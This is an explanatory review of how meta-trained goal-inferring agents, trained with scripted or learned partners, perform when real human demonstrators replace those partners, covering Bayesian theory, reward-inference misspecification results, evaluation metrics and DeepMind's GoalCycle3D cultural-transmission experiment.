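# How goal-inferring agents trained with artificial partners fare with real human demonstrators

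## What changes when a person replaces the training partner

A goal-inferring agent is a program that isn't told its goal and has to work it out, within one episode of play, from the behaviour of another player. This player, the demonstrator, knows the goal and reveals it by acting on it. Researchers have built such agents for grid games, simulated apartments and 3D obstacle courses, mostly in the hope of making an assistant that can learn what a person wants without anyone having to write it as a formula. The agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, and an artificial player normally stands in for the person during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether the agent still identifies the goal correctly when a real person takes over, and this is harder to test than it seems.

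### A helper, a partner and two kinds of fruit

For *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) built a game for two players, a partner and a helper, and later had people play the partner. The game takes place on a five-by-five grid with ten pieces of fruit, some lemons and some plums. Both players move at the same time, one cell per step, for ten steps, and pick up any fruit in the cells they enter. Each piece of the right kind earns the pair a point, and each piece of the wrong kind loses them one. Only the partner knows which kind is right, and the two can't talk, so the helper has to infer it from where the partner walks.

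The helper learns to play by meta-training, which means training a network on many tasks so that it can later learn a new one from what it sees in a single episode, with its weights fixed. For each task, a program scatters the fruit, picks lemons or plums at random as the right fruit, and passes that choice only to the partner. As both players act, the helper's network takes in the current view at every step and updates a memory that starts each episode blank. The partner's turn towards a lemon at step two can therefore still affect where the helper goes at step nine. The players receive their points only after the episode ends, so the helper cannot find out which fruit is right by trying one. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights towards behaviour that would have scored better, and the program draws a new task.

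The weights can store a procedure for watching the partner, settling on a fruit and going to get it. Storing "gather lemons" would not be useful, since that would be wrong half the time. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, call the slow adjustment of weights the outer loop and the quick learning inside an episode the inner loop. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the inner loop can keep running in the network's activity after the engineers freeze the weights.

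Beck and colleagues warn that meta-training fits the learning procedure to the training data and may make it less general, and that agents which rely on this kind of memory may do badly on tasks outside the range they trained on. For a helper, that range includes the partners it trained with. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes this point formally by describing a robot that assigns a probability to each possible goal and updates those probabilities after every human action. The size of each update depends on the person's whole way of acting, because that determines how likely the action would have been under each goal. A step towards a lemon is strong evidence that a partner wants the lemon if that partner always takes the shortest path, but almost no evidence if the partner wanders. A helper trained only with partners who take the shortest path has learned to interpret only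 that kind of behaviour, so it may read too much into the steps of a person who wanders.

### Why the partner is seldom a person

Agents are trained with artificial partners mainly because training takes so many episodes. For the version of the fruit game that people later played, Woodward and colleagues trained each pair with 40,000 updates of 100 episodes each, or four million episodes. If an episode took ten seconds, a human partner would have had to play for about 11,000 hours.

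Researchers use either a scripted partner, whose behaviour they write by hand or compute with a planner, or a learned partner, a network trained by reinforcement learning without human data. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, used a scripted bot that is given the correct order for visiting a set of coloured spheres. It steers through the exact centre of each sphere, although touching the edge would be enough. The simulated human in *MindZero* (2026) follows a more elaborate script. It takes shortest paths, alternates between moving and pausing when it carries something, and takes a random action 15% of the time during evaluation. The fruit game used a learned partner. The partner and helper networks both started untrained and learned to play together.

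Testing takes far fewer episodes than training, but people are often too slow even for testing, so researchers use a human proxy instead. A proxy is either a recording of a person or a human model, which is a program that predicts what a person would do. Human models are either fitted to human data or assumed to resemble people. Many come from behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict recorded human actions. Bhoopchand and colleagues judged it infeasible to evaluate their agents with live people throughout training, so a team member played each test task once and they replayed the recording. In a live trial, by contrast, a person acts with the agent in real time and can react to it.

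How well a human proxy predicts results with real people seems to vary with the task and the agents, so a proxy that works in one case is a weak guide to the next. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) paired four agents with a learned human model and then with 36 students in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup against the clock. In a kitchen where either cook could manage alone, the agents scored between 100 and 160 with the model and between 23 and 76 with the students, and the agent that scored highest with the model came third with the students. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, reports closer agreement. For the assistant it examined most closely, outcomes with a model in the human role agreed with those from real participants about as well as the participants agreed with one another, though there were only three participants.

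### Three suspected causes of failure

A helper may do well with its training partner but badly with a person. One possible reason is suboptimality, the ways in which people depart from the best route to their goal. Someone looking for scissors might open the wrong drawer by mistake, or might have moved house last month and open the same wrong drawer every evening out of habit. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of how to model human investors, makes the same distinction between random errors and systematic biases. Random slips tend to average out over several moves, whereas a habit gives the helper the same misleading evidence each time. The standard model of human error assumes that people are more likely to choose better options and treats their remaining choices as noise. According to *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), this model fails when people err systematically, and in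 some environments it predicts their behavior no better than a random baseline does. A scripted partner with 15% random moves therefore imitates people's slips but not their habits.

Replacing the training partner with a person can also break the conventions learned in training. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both players follow it. For example, when a phone call drops, either person can ring back as long as the other waits. Two networks that train together can settle on a convention that no person would guess. In *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), the learned partner picked up the first object if it was of the wanted kind and otherwise stood still, and the helper came to treat stillness as a sign that the other kind was wanted. This code is efficient between the two networks, but a person may stand still for other reasons. If a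 lemon appears first and a person who wants lemons hesitates while finding the right key, a helper using this code would infer that they want plums.

The last possible source of difficulty is style, which covers pace, pauses, choice of route, grip, and anything else about how a person acts that does not depend on the goal. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the human movement in their recordings as near-optimal but clearly unlike a bot's. The player needed a few seconds to get situated and did not take an identical path on repeated laps. A human onlooker could still recognise the goal, but these differences can confuse an agent whose previous demonstrators all set off at once and never varied their path.

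These causes overlap, which makes failures hard to diagnose. A two-second pause is strictly suboptimal because it wastes time, but it may also be how this person usually plays, and a helper with the wrong convention will interpret it as a message. Observing that the helper goes wrong after a pause doesn't show which of these caused the error. To find out, researchers have to vary the partner deliberately and see which change makes the helper fail.

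### Copying, coordinating and inferring a goal

Studies of agents that learn from or work with people often report success at one of three abilities as if it were success at all three.

The agent that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained could follow a demonstrator round the spheres and carry on after the demonstrator had vanished. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether it had memorised a route through space or the order of the spheres, and they propose testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the demonstrator leaves. An agent that had learned only the route would then go to where the spheres had been. The fruit game has a similar safeguard against path copying, because fruit disappears once the partner picks it up. A helper earns nothing by retracing the partner's steps and has to go after other fruit of the same kind.

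When two players coordinate on a known task, they have to divide the work but don't have to infer its goal. In Overcooked, for example, both players know they are making soup. The agent has to stay out of the other cook's way, fetch onions and perhaps take what the other cook hands over.

The lemon-and-plum helper has to infer a hidden goal. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) sets a larger version of this problem, in which a helper in a simulated apartment must work out which of 661 possible household goals someone is pursuing (how many plates, which glasses, which table) while already helping them.

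Success at copying or coordinating is weak evidence that an agent can infer goals. An agent that fails as soon as a human moves erratically is unlikely to infer much from that human, so passing such a test removes one reason for doubt, but an agent can pass without representing any goal. On tests of inference, the meaning of a score depends on the number of possible goals. An accuracy of 60% would be remarkable with 661 goals but poor with two fruits, where a helper that guesses is right half the time.

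### What to measure

The joint score, the total the two players earn together, is the most common measure and the easiest to collect. A better measure compares the joint score with what the person achieves alone. Woodward and colleagues had every participant play with and without the assistant and also logged which player earned each point. Puig and colleagues use speedup, the number of steps a task takes without help divided by the number it takes with help, minus one. A task that takes 100 steps without help and 80 with it has a speedup of 0.25.

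Neither figure shows directly which goal the agent acted on. In the fruit game, this is simple to check by counting the episodes in which the helper went for the wrong fruit. Puig and colleagues score the overlap between the items in the inferred goal and those in the real one, but they report this score only for episodes in which a planner played the demonstrator. For episodes with human players, they report only speedup. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) tracks the probability that a robot's software assigns to the participant's true goal. With four candidate goals, this probability starts at 0.25, and in the pilot with people it rose on average after each update. Tracking it requires a system that keeps an explicit list of probabilities. A meta-trained network keeps whatever it has inferred in its memory, so researchers usually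 have to judge what it inferred from its behaviour.

Direct tests are needed because a person's slowness alone can lower the joint score. In an invented example, an episode lasts 20 steps and there is plenty of fruit. The helper waits until its partner has picked up one piece, then gathers a piece every four steps. A brisk partner also takes four steps per piece, while a slow one takes eight.

| Invented case | Partner's points | Helper's points | Joint score | Partner alone | Helper picks the right fruit |
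|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk partner, helper always reads the goal | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 100% |
| Slow person, helper always reads the goal | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| Brisk person, helper tosses a coin | 5 | 0 on average | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The joint score falls from 9 to 5 with the slow person and also from 9 to 5 with the guessing helper, so that column alone can't distinguish a helper that infers goals perfectly from one that guesses. The helper's own points are a better measure, but they still depend on the person's speed. The slow person reveals the goal at step eight instead of step four, so the helper gets one fewer piece of fruit. Comparing each score with solo play does separate the two cases, because the slow person gains three points from the helper while the brisk partner gains none from the guessing helper. Even this comparison can mislead, since the slow person's score rises by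 150% and the brisk partner's in the top row by only 80% with an identical helper, which leaves the last column as the only one that isolates the inference.

Pace may well account for part of the fall that Biswas and colleagues saw between the human model and the students, 64% of whom said they were unfamiliar with the game. Their study also shows how a joint score can overrate an agent. People compensate for a partner who does little, so a pair can score respectably even if the agent contributed almost nothing. They counted how often one cook's action set up a useful action by the other, such as leaving an onion on the counter that the other cook then put in the soup. This count correlated strongly with the score in a kitchen that forced the players to cooperate (0.81), but only weakly where cooperation was optional (0.19).

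An agent may perform worse with any partner it did not train with, human or not. The transfer gap is therefore the loss in performance when people replace *unseen artificial partners* on the same tasks. A comparison with the agent's own training partner would not separate the effect of the new partner being human from the effect of it being unfamiliar.

Few studies do all of this at once, and different kinds of evidence cover different parts. Theory can show which mismatches between demonstrator and training partner must mislead an agent, given the theory's assumptions, but not how often real people produce them. Replayed recordings allow clean comparisons because every agent sees exactly the same human moves, but the recorded demonstrator can't react to the agent. In live trials, the demonstrator can react. Trials with a hidden goal address the question most directly, while those with a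 shared task mainly show whether an agent can cope with human timing and habits. Robot experiments add bodies, cameras and human hands that look nothing like the robot's. Identifying the cause of a failure requires a controlled comparison, in which researchers change only the training partner and test the resulting agents with the same people.

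## What theory predicts when the demonstrator differs from the training partner

Theory describes fairly exactly what a meta-trained helper learns about its training partner, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The rule requires a prior, the probability of each goal before anyone moves, and a likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under each goal. The helper learns both from the frequencies in its training episodes, so its likelihood describes how the training partner acts.

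### Why meta-training approximates Bayes' rule

Suppose the partner in the lemon-and-plum game steps towards the right fruit 95% of the time and towards the wrong one 5% of the time. Lemons are the right fruit in about 500 of every 1,000 training episodes. About 475 of those lemon episodes open with a step towards a lemon, and so do about 25 of the plum episodes, because the partner sometimes slips. So of the 500 episodes that open with a step towards a lemon, 475 are lemon episodes. Training favours weights that score well across all 500, and those weights make the helper act as if lemons were 95% likely. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but the network doesn't need to compute it explicitly, because the training episodes already occur in the right proportions.

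Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this into a general argument. Their simplest case is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. A program picks a hidden setting θ at random, such as the bias of a coin, and generates a sequence from it. The network sees the sequence but not θ, and its penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that came next. Over many sequences, the smallest average penalty belongs to a network whose predictions satisfy

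P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past), summed over all θ.

The Bayesian answer is a weighted sum of the predictions under each possible setting, where the past determines the weights. The network's memory must hold whatever summary of the past this sum requires. For a coin, the summary is the number of heads and tails so far. For the two fruits, it is the lead, the number of steps towards one fruit minus the number towards the other.

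The coin example applies to helpers if θ is the goal and the sequence is the partner's moves. P(next | θ, past) then describes how the partner pursues a goal. Ortega and colleagues show that the argument also holds for agents that act for reward, although training is harder because the agent's changing behaviour affects what it sees. They state that the argument assumes training finds the best solution, the network can represent it, and the process generating the data is in the training set. The last assumption may well fail with a real person.

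Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the argument on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the calculated solutions. To compare how the two worked internally, the researchers fitted translations between the networks' memory states and those of the calculated solutions. Translating the networks' states into the calculated solutions' states preserved the outputs well, but the reverse translation sometimes failed, probably because the networks stored details that the calculated solutions discard, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

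This is good evidence for the theory, but it comes from tasks where the theory is easiest to satisfy. None of the 14 tasks includes another player, and every training episode lasted 20 steps. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best behaviour, or training may end before reaching it. For a helper in a simulated apartment, Bayesian inference is therefore an idealisation of what the network does.

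With a person, the idealisation can fail in two ways. The person may make familiar moves in unfamiliar proportions, in which case the network applies Bayes' rule correctly but with the training partners' frequencies, and the size of the error is predictable. Or the person may do something that no training partner ever did, such as stopping halfway to look around. The network might ignore the pause or take it as a sign that the person wants plums. Bayes' rule can't predict which, because the training data contain no frequencies for the pause. Ortega and colleagues note that when a network meets a combination of input and memory that never came up in training, its accuracy depends on how well it generalises.

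Private conventions between a helper and its training partner, such as standing still to ask for the other kind of object, are one case in which a human demonstrator's actions come in unfamiliar proportions. A helper trained on this convention would treat stillness as almost conclusive evidence that the person wants the other kind of object, so one hesitation would outweigh several ordinary steps.

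### A hasty agent and a patient one

A small calculation shows how much damage the wrong proportions can do. Suppose the two goals are equally likely, steps are independent, and the agent commits to a goal once it is 95% sure. In a trained agent, this threshold would depend on how much worse a mistake is than a delay. After one step by the training partner, the odds that it wants the fruit it stepped towards are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. The agent therefore commits after that one step and is wrong 5% of the time.

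If the demonstrator is instead a person who steps towards the right fruit only 70% of the time, the agent still commits after one step with 95% confidence, but it is wrong 30% of the time.

An agent with the right model of this person would treat each step as evidence with odds of only 7 to 3. Odds from independent steps multiply, so a lead of three steps gives (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is 93% and not quite enough. The agent therefore waits for a lead of four, which gives 29.6 to 1, or 97%, and errs about 3% of the time. Each step adds 0.4 to the lead on average, so the wait is about nine steps, allowing for the few episodes in which the wrong fruit reaches a lead of four first.

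Nine steps is nearly all of a ten-step episode in the original fruit game, so even a perfectly informed helper would have almost no time left to help this person. Some loss of performance with people is therefore unavoidable, whatever partner the helper trained with, because people give weaker evidence about their goals.

The hasty agent is overconfident, but the evidence it collects still favors the correct goal. If its designers raised the threshold from 95% to 99.99%, it too would wait for a lead of four, because a lead of three gives it odds of 6,859 to 1 and it would need 9,999 to 1. It would then treat the person exactly as the well-informed agent does, but it would need to watch a training partner for four or five steps when one would be enough.

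### Habits are worse than slips

A higher threshold helps only if most of the person's steps point to the right goal. A shopper who always inspects the alternative before taking the fruit they came for might take 60% of their steps towards the wrong fruit. For this shopper, the table gives the chance that most of the observed steps point to the wrong fruit, again treating steps as independent.

| Steps watched | Person who slips at random (30% of steps wrong) | Shopper with a habit (60% of steps wrong) |
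|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

Watching longer corrects for slips but makes errors from the habit more likely. An agent that waits for a lead of four steps is wrong about the shopper 84% of the time, while one that commits after a single step is wrong 60% of the time. A real detour would be continuous and eventually end, and the agent might correct its mistake when it sees the shopper pick up a lemon, but by then it may have spent most of the episode fetching plums.

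In theory, the agent won't notice that a demonstrator differs from its training partner, even when the evidence is strong. Suppose it has watched 20 steps, 12 towards the plums and 8 towards the lemons. A training partner that slips 5% of the time would stray from its goal eight or more times in 20 only about three times in a million, so this is clearly not a training partner. But the agent uses Bayes' rule only to compare the goals with each other. The steps are very unlikely under either goal but less so under plums, so the agent ends up 99.999% sure of plums. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes this as a general property of Bayes-optimal agents, which act in new situations "as if the uncertainty were known", and proposes changes to meta-training that make agents respond to their own lack of knowledge. A helper that could recognise an unfamiliar kind of player could wait or ask,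 though recognising this wouldn't tell it which fruit the shopper wanted.

### Why watching cannot reveal the habit

An agent can't work out both the shopper's habit and their goal from behaviour alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this for people in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. Their observer knows the environment and can already predict everything the person will do, so it only has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

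Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly that behaviour. In a less contrived example, someone who wants lemons and pursues them competently behaves just like someone who hates lemons but consistently acts against that preference. The observer can't rule out either, and watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help.

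Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations doesn't remove the silly ones among these. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Some of the shortest descriptions are degenerate, for instance that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that they want to perform exactly the actions they perform. A sensible account, with real desires and recognisable biases, takes a longer program. Its mirror image, with all the desires reversed, takes a program of about the same length as the sensible account. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

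A goal-inferring agent can still succeed with people, but it needs an assumption about how they turn goals into actions, and that assumption can't come from the behaviour it is interpreting. In meta-training, it comes from the training partner. The partner's planner stays the same while the goal varies, so the network never has to infer both, and it will interpret the shopper as a training partner who wants plums. Researchers can also avoid having to infer both, because they can tell participants which fruit to collect. Once they know the goal, they can measure how participants pursue it and use that data to build training partners.

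### How wrong the assumed model can be

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and most of its methods assume a planner. A common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total future reward from taking the action and then acting optimally, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β rises their choices approach optimal. If a step towards the right fruit is worth one point more than a step away, the training partner in the example has a β of about 2.9 and the person who slips about 0.85. No positive β describes the shopper, who chooses the worse step more often than the better one.

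Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found exactly how far a real demonstrator can depart from the model before the inference can fail. Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally. The inferred reward is then guaranteed to have the same optimal behaviour as the true one if, and only if, the demonstrator's most likely actions in every situation are the optimal ones. How often the demonstrator slips doesn't matter, and neither does an error in β. The person who slips 30% of the time meets the condition, but the shopper does not. If the observer instead assumes perfect play, any departure from it removes the guarantee.

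The condition applies to an observer with unlimited data, so it offers limited reassurance about a helper. A guarantee about what an agent would eventually believe doesn't help if the agent commits after one step.

Other mistakes in the model do more damage. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all possible ways of behaving identically, to 1, where they are opposites. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts future rewards, or about what effects actions have, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. In any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, even a very small error in the observed behaviour can push the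 error in the inferred reward close to 1.

That last result has a fairly benign cause. Someone who barely cares which fruit they get will take nearly as many steps towards one as towards the other, so a tiny change in their behaviour can turn a slight preference for lemons into a slight preference for plums. The scale doesn't measure the strength of preferences, so these two count as opposites. In the fruit game nobody is nearly indifferent, because the right fruit always earns a point and the wrong one always loses one. The slipping person goes 70–30 in favour of one fruit or the other, and a small error can't turn one pattern into the other.

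The negative theorems cover a very wide range of reward functions, whereas a goal-inferring agent usually chooses from a list of two fruits or a few hundred household tasks. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a shorter list may remove the counterexamples, provided that it contains what the person wants, which is easy to ensure in a game but much harder in a home. A short list also doesn't help with the shopper, for whom the Boltzmann model fails even with only two possible goals.

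Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although their paper also begins with a negative theorem. For any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, they construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They do this by adding a narrow spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions, and only under a reward that the observer would otherwise have dismissed. The spikes are so thin that they hardly change the demonstrator's overall behaviour, yet they determine which reward the recording is evidence for. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, which seems right because the spikes have to be chosen after seeing the data.

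Their positive theorem excludes spikes through an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as one option becomes more rewarding, a person who has come to prefer it never switches back. It also requires each additional bit of reward to change behaviour by more than some minimum, which a constant c measures. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model.

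The error of the human model here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If the bound holds, any improvement in the human model lowers the limit on the error in the inferred reward, and small modelling errors can't cause large errors in that reward.

It is uncertain whether log-concavity holds for real people. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem that violates it. Skalse and Abate object that nobody has shown the condition to be typical, and that the theorem also assumes a single best-fitting reward when there are usually many. They add that two rewards can be close on the theorem's measure of distance and still lead to opposite behaviour.

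With a short list of goals, the size of the modelling error can also be a poor guide to the harm it does. If an agent expects 70% of steps to point the right way and only 45% of the person's steps do, the divergence is about 0.13. For the hasty agent, which expected 95% from a person who managed 70%, it is 0.32. More observation can correct the hasty agent's mistakes but not the first agent's, because most of the steps the first agent sees point the wrong way.

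Hong and colleagues also tried their idea on human data. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's location. The players' errors were systematic: they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network by behaviour cloning on all the players' recordings and treated it as the true human. They then gave the observer a model that mixed a near-perfect pilot with this cloned human. As the human share grew, the inferred location became steadily more accurate, with no sudden failures. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The observer had to infer only a single number, and the better models were closer to the truth by construction, because they contained more of the network that produced the behaviour.

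### Irrational people can be easy to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that irrationality can also help a robot infer rewards. They compared how well a robot did this with people who had different kinds of irrationality, using randomly generated decision problems and a driving task. When the robot knew the kind and degree of a person's irrationality, it inferred rewards better from some irrational people than from a perfectly rational one.

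Perfect choices can reveal less about what a person values than imperfect ones. A person who always takes the best fruit behaves the same way whether it is worth slightly more than the next best or ten times as much. If a person makes more mistakes when little is at stake, the frequency of those mistakes indicates the size of the difference. Skalse and Abate prove that a correct Boltzmann model recovers the full ranking of ways to behave, while optimal behaviour generally leaves part of it undetermined.

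An agent that knows about the habit can infer even the shopper's goal. It treats each step towards the plums as evidence for lemons, at odds of 3 to 2. Because these odds are weak, the agent has to wait until one fruit leads by eight steps, which takes about 37 steps, but it then errs less than 4% of the time. A stronger habit would make the goal easier to infer. If the shopper headed for the wrong fruit 95% of the time, each step would be as informative as the training partner's, and an agent that knew this could commit after one step.

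The agent needs the right model of the demonstrator, however. When Chan and colleagues had the robot assume Boltzmann rationality for everyone, the resulting loss was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. In one of their examples, a person in a grid world looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because the better one is out of view. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one. This suggests that adding irrationality to training partners will help only if it resembles the irrationality of real people.

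### Doing a task and showing it

People also change how they act when they know someone is learning from them. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) built a Bayesian model of a person who acts in order to teach, and tested it in two experiments. Human participants systematically changed their behaviour when teaching, in line with the model. Standard inverse reinforcement learning methods learned better from these deliberate demonstrations, even though those methods do not model teaching.

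An invented example shows why. A person stands at the bottom of a grid, with a lime three cells straight up, a lemon three up and one to the right, and a plum three up and one to the left. Someone who simply wants the lemon can step right at any point, so if they choose among the four shortest paths at random, they will start by going up three times out of four. Someone who wants to *show* that they are after the lemon will step right immediately, because that path is just as short and its first move reveals the goal.

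An observer can therefore make two opposite mistakes. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if they simply pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they act to teach a robot that expects literal behaviour. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that a pedagogic robot with a literal person always does worse than a literal robot with a pedagogic person.

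The grid makes the result plausible. A literal robot that sees a step to the right correctly infers the lemon, whether or not the person meant to teach. If it sees a step up, it gives the lime a 40% probability and the lemon and the plum 30% each. A pedagogic robot that sees a step up becomes certain of the lime, because it assumes that anyone who wanted the lemon or the plum would have stepped sideways. With a person who wants the lemon and isn't trying to teach, this robot is wrong three times out of four.

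Meta-training can produce either kind of robot, depending on the partner. A scripted partner that takes shortest paths mostly just does the task, though scripts can include some showing. For example, the bot that Bhoopchand and colleagues used probably makes its target easier to recognise by aiming for the centre of each sphere. A learned partner that shares its score with the helper scores higher when the helper understands it sooner, so reinforcement learning pushes it towards showing, and the helper learns to expect this. If Milli and Dragan's result carries over, a helper trained with a learned partner should lose more performance when people just do the task than a helper trained with a plain script loses when people try to teach.

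The proof assumes that the pedagogic person knows how the robot learns and teaches accordingly, but real people have to guess how it learns. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that showing depends on both sides knowing that the actor means to convey something, and that this shared understanding gives a pause or an exaggerated movement its meaning. A participant who exaggerates as if teaching a person may only confuse a network that has never seen the gesture. The instructions in a live trial could therefore affect its result, since participants who know that the helper is watching them may start to teach, while those who don't will simply pick fruit.

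## Replayed human trajectories in a 3D world

Bhoopchand and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a real person differs enough from a training partner to mislead an agent. Their agent, whose task involved coloured spheres, trained only with a scripted bot and then had to learn from recordings of a person. They published the results in a 2022 preprint and a 2023 journal article.

### A hidden order of spheres

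The agent moves around GoalCycle3D, a simulated world about the size of a large garden. The ground is bumpy, with pillars to walk around and bars to jump over, and a program generates new worlds for training. Each world usually contains four or five coloured spheres and has a hidden cyclic order, such as red, blue, green, yellow, white and back to red. A player gains a point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses one for entering a wrong sphere. The first sphere a player enters always gives a point, and following the order in reverse scores equally well. A player who picks an order at random has a one in twelve chance of choosing a correct one with five spheres, and a one in three chance with four.

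The agent sees its points as it earns them, so unlike the helper in the fruit game, it could in principle find the order by trial and error. It can also watch the bot. The bot doesn't learn, and it gains nothing when the agent understands it, because each player keeps its own points. The two therefore can't develop a private convention, so the experiment's design rules out one suspected cause of failure with people.

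### What the agent needed in training

Like the helper in the fruit game, the agent has a memory that it updates at every step. During training, it also had to predict the bot's position relative to its own, with a penalty for errors. This prediction task, which Bhoopchand and colleagues call an attention loss, pushed the network to track the bot. When they removed the memory, the bot or the prediction task, the agent scored nothing. Without the bot, it learned to avoid the spheres.

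Agents in other environments have also failed to learn imitation through reinforcement learning alone. In *The SocialAI School* (2023), three agents trained on five problems, but none learned to imitate in a way it could apply to a door, which was new to them.

Training also uses expert dropout, which makes the bot vanish and reappear at random during an episode. Each step has a small chance of a switch, giving between 2 and 40 switches per 1,800-step episode. While the bot is hidden, the agent can only earn points by remembering what it saw. An agent trained with the bot always in view learned to follow it but couldn't carry on alone.

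The last component, automatic domain randomisation, widens the range of training tasks as the agent improves. It controls seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the bot's speed and the chance that the bot vanishes or reappears. For each setting, the program regularly tests the agent at the edge of the current range. The range expands if the agent learns well from the bot there and shrinks if it learns badly.

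Two of these settings vary the demonstrator, but only in limited ways. One controls the bot's speed, and by the end its slowest speed was about two-thirds of its fastest. The researchers describe the other as making the bot less reliable, meaning that it disappeared more often, but it visited the spheres in the correct order whenever it was visible.

Training the main agent took more than 300 hours at about four million steps an hour. That comes to at least 1.2 billion steps, or some 670,000 full episodes.

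### Measuring what the agent takes from a demonstrator

To separate learning from a demonstrator from general skill, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare three scores on the same task. *A*<sub>full</sub> is the agent's score when the demonstrator stays for the whole episode, *A*<sub>half</sub> its score when the demonstrator leaves halfway, and *A*<sub>solo</sub> its score when the demonstrator never appears. *E* is the demonstrator's own score over a whole episode. They call the resulting measure cultural transmission, or CT:

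CT = ½ × (*A*<sub>full</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>) / *E* + ½ × (*A*<sub>half</sub> − *A*<sub>solo</sub>) / *E*

Suppose the demonstrator scores 20. A pure follower copies the demonstrator perfectly but remembers nothing, so it scores 20 when the demonstrator stays throughout, 10 when the demonstrator leaves halfway, and 0 alone. Its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20, or 0.75. The table compares it with three other invented agents.

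| Invented agent | Demonstrator present throughout | Demonstrator leaves halfway | Alone | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure follower | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Perfect learner | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Solves the task without help | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0.75 |

The perfect learner scores 1 because it loses nothing when the demonstrator leaves. The last row shows that an agent with some memory can get the same CT as one with none. The team acknowledged this weakness in its preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), and therefore also tested recall separately.

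When the researchers trained an agent on simple worlds without automatic domain randomisation, CT climbed to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow the bot, then approached 1 as it learned to remember the order. CT then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept rising. By then, the agent was finding a rewarding order by trial and error, using its own points as feedback, and completing the cycle more efficiently than the bot.

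Automatic domain randomisation prevented this last phase by making the tasks harder whenever CT went above 0.85 and easier whenever it fell below 0.75. This kept the agent dependent on a demonstrator, which the researchers wanted for a test of learning from people.

### The test with a recorded person

The human demonstrations were recordings of a team member who knew the correct order. During replay, the researchers switched off collisions so that the agent couldn't knock the recorded player off course. They picked the test tasks by hand and kept them out of training.

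In flat worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, the agent reached a final CT of 0.85. The score was lower with five spheres, which is harder because there are twelve different cycles to tell apart instead of three. The agent's performance also fell in larger worlds.

An agent that only followed would have to outscore its demonstrator by 13% to reach a CT of 0.85, so this agent almost certainly remembered something from the human recordings. How much it remembered is less clear. If it scored nothing alone, it could have followed and remembered about equally well, with both scores at 85% of the demonstrator's, or it could have followed perfectly and recovered only 40% of the available points from memory after the demonstrator left.

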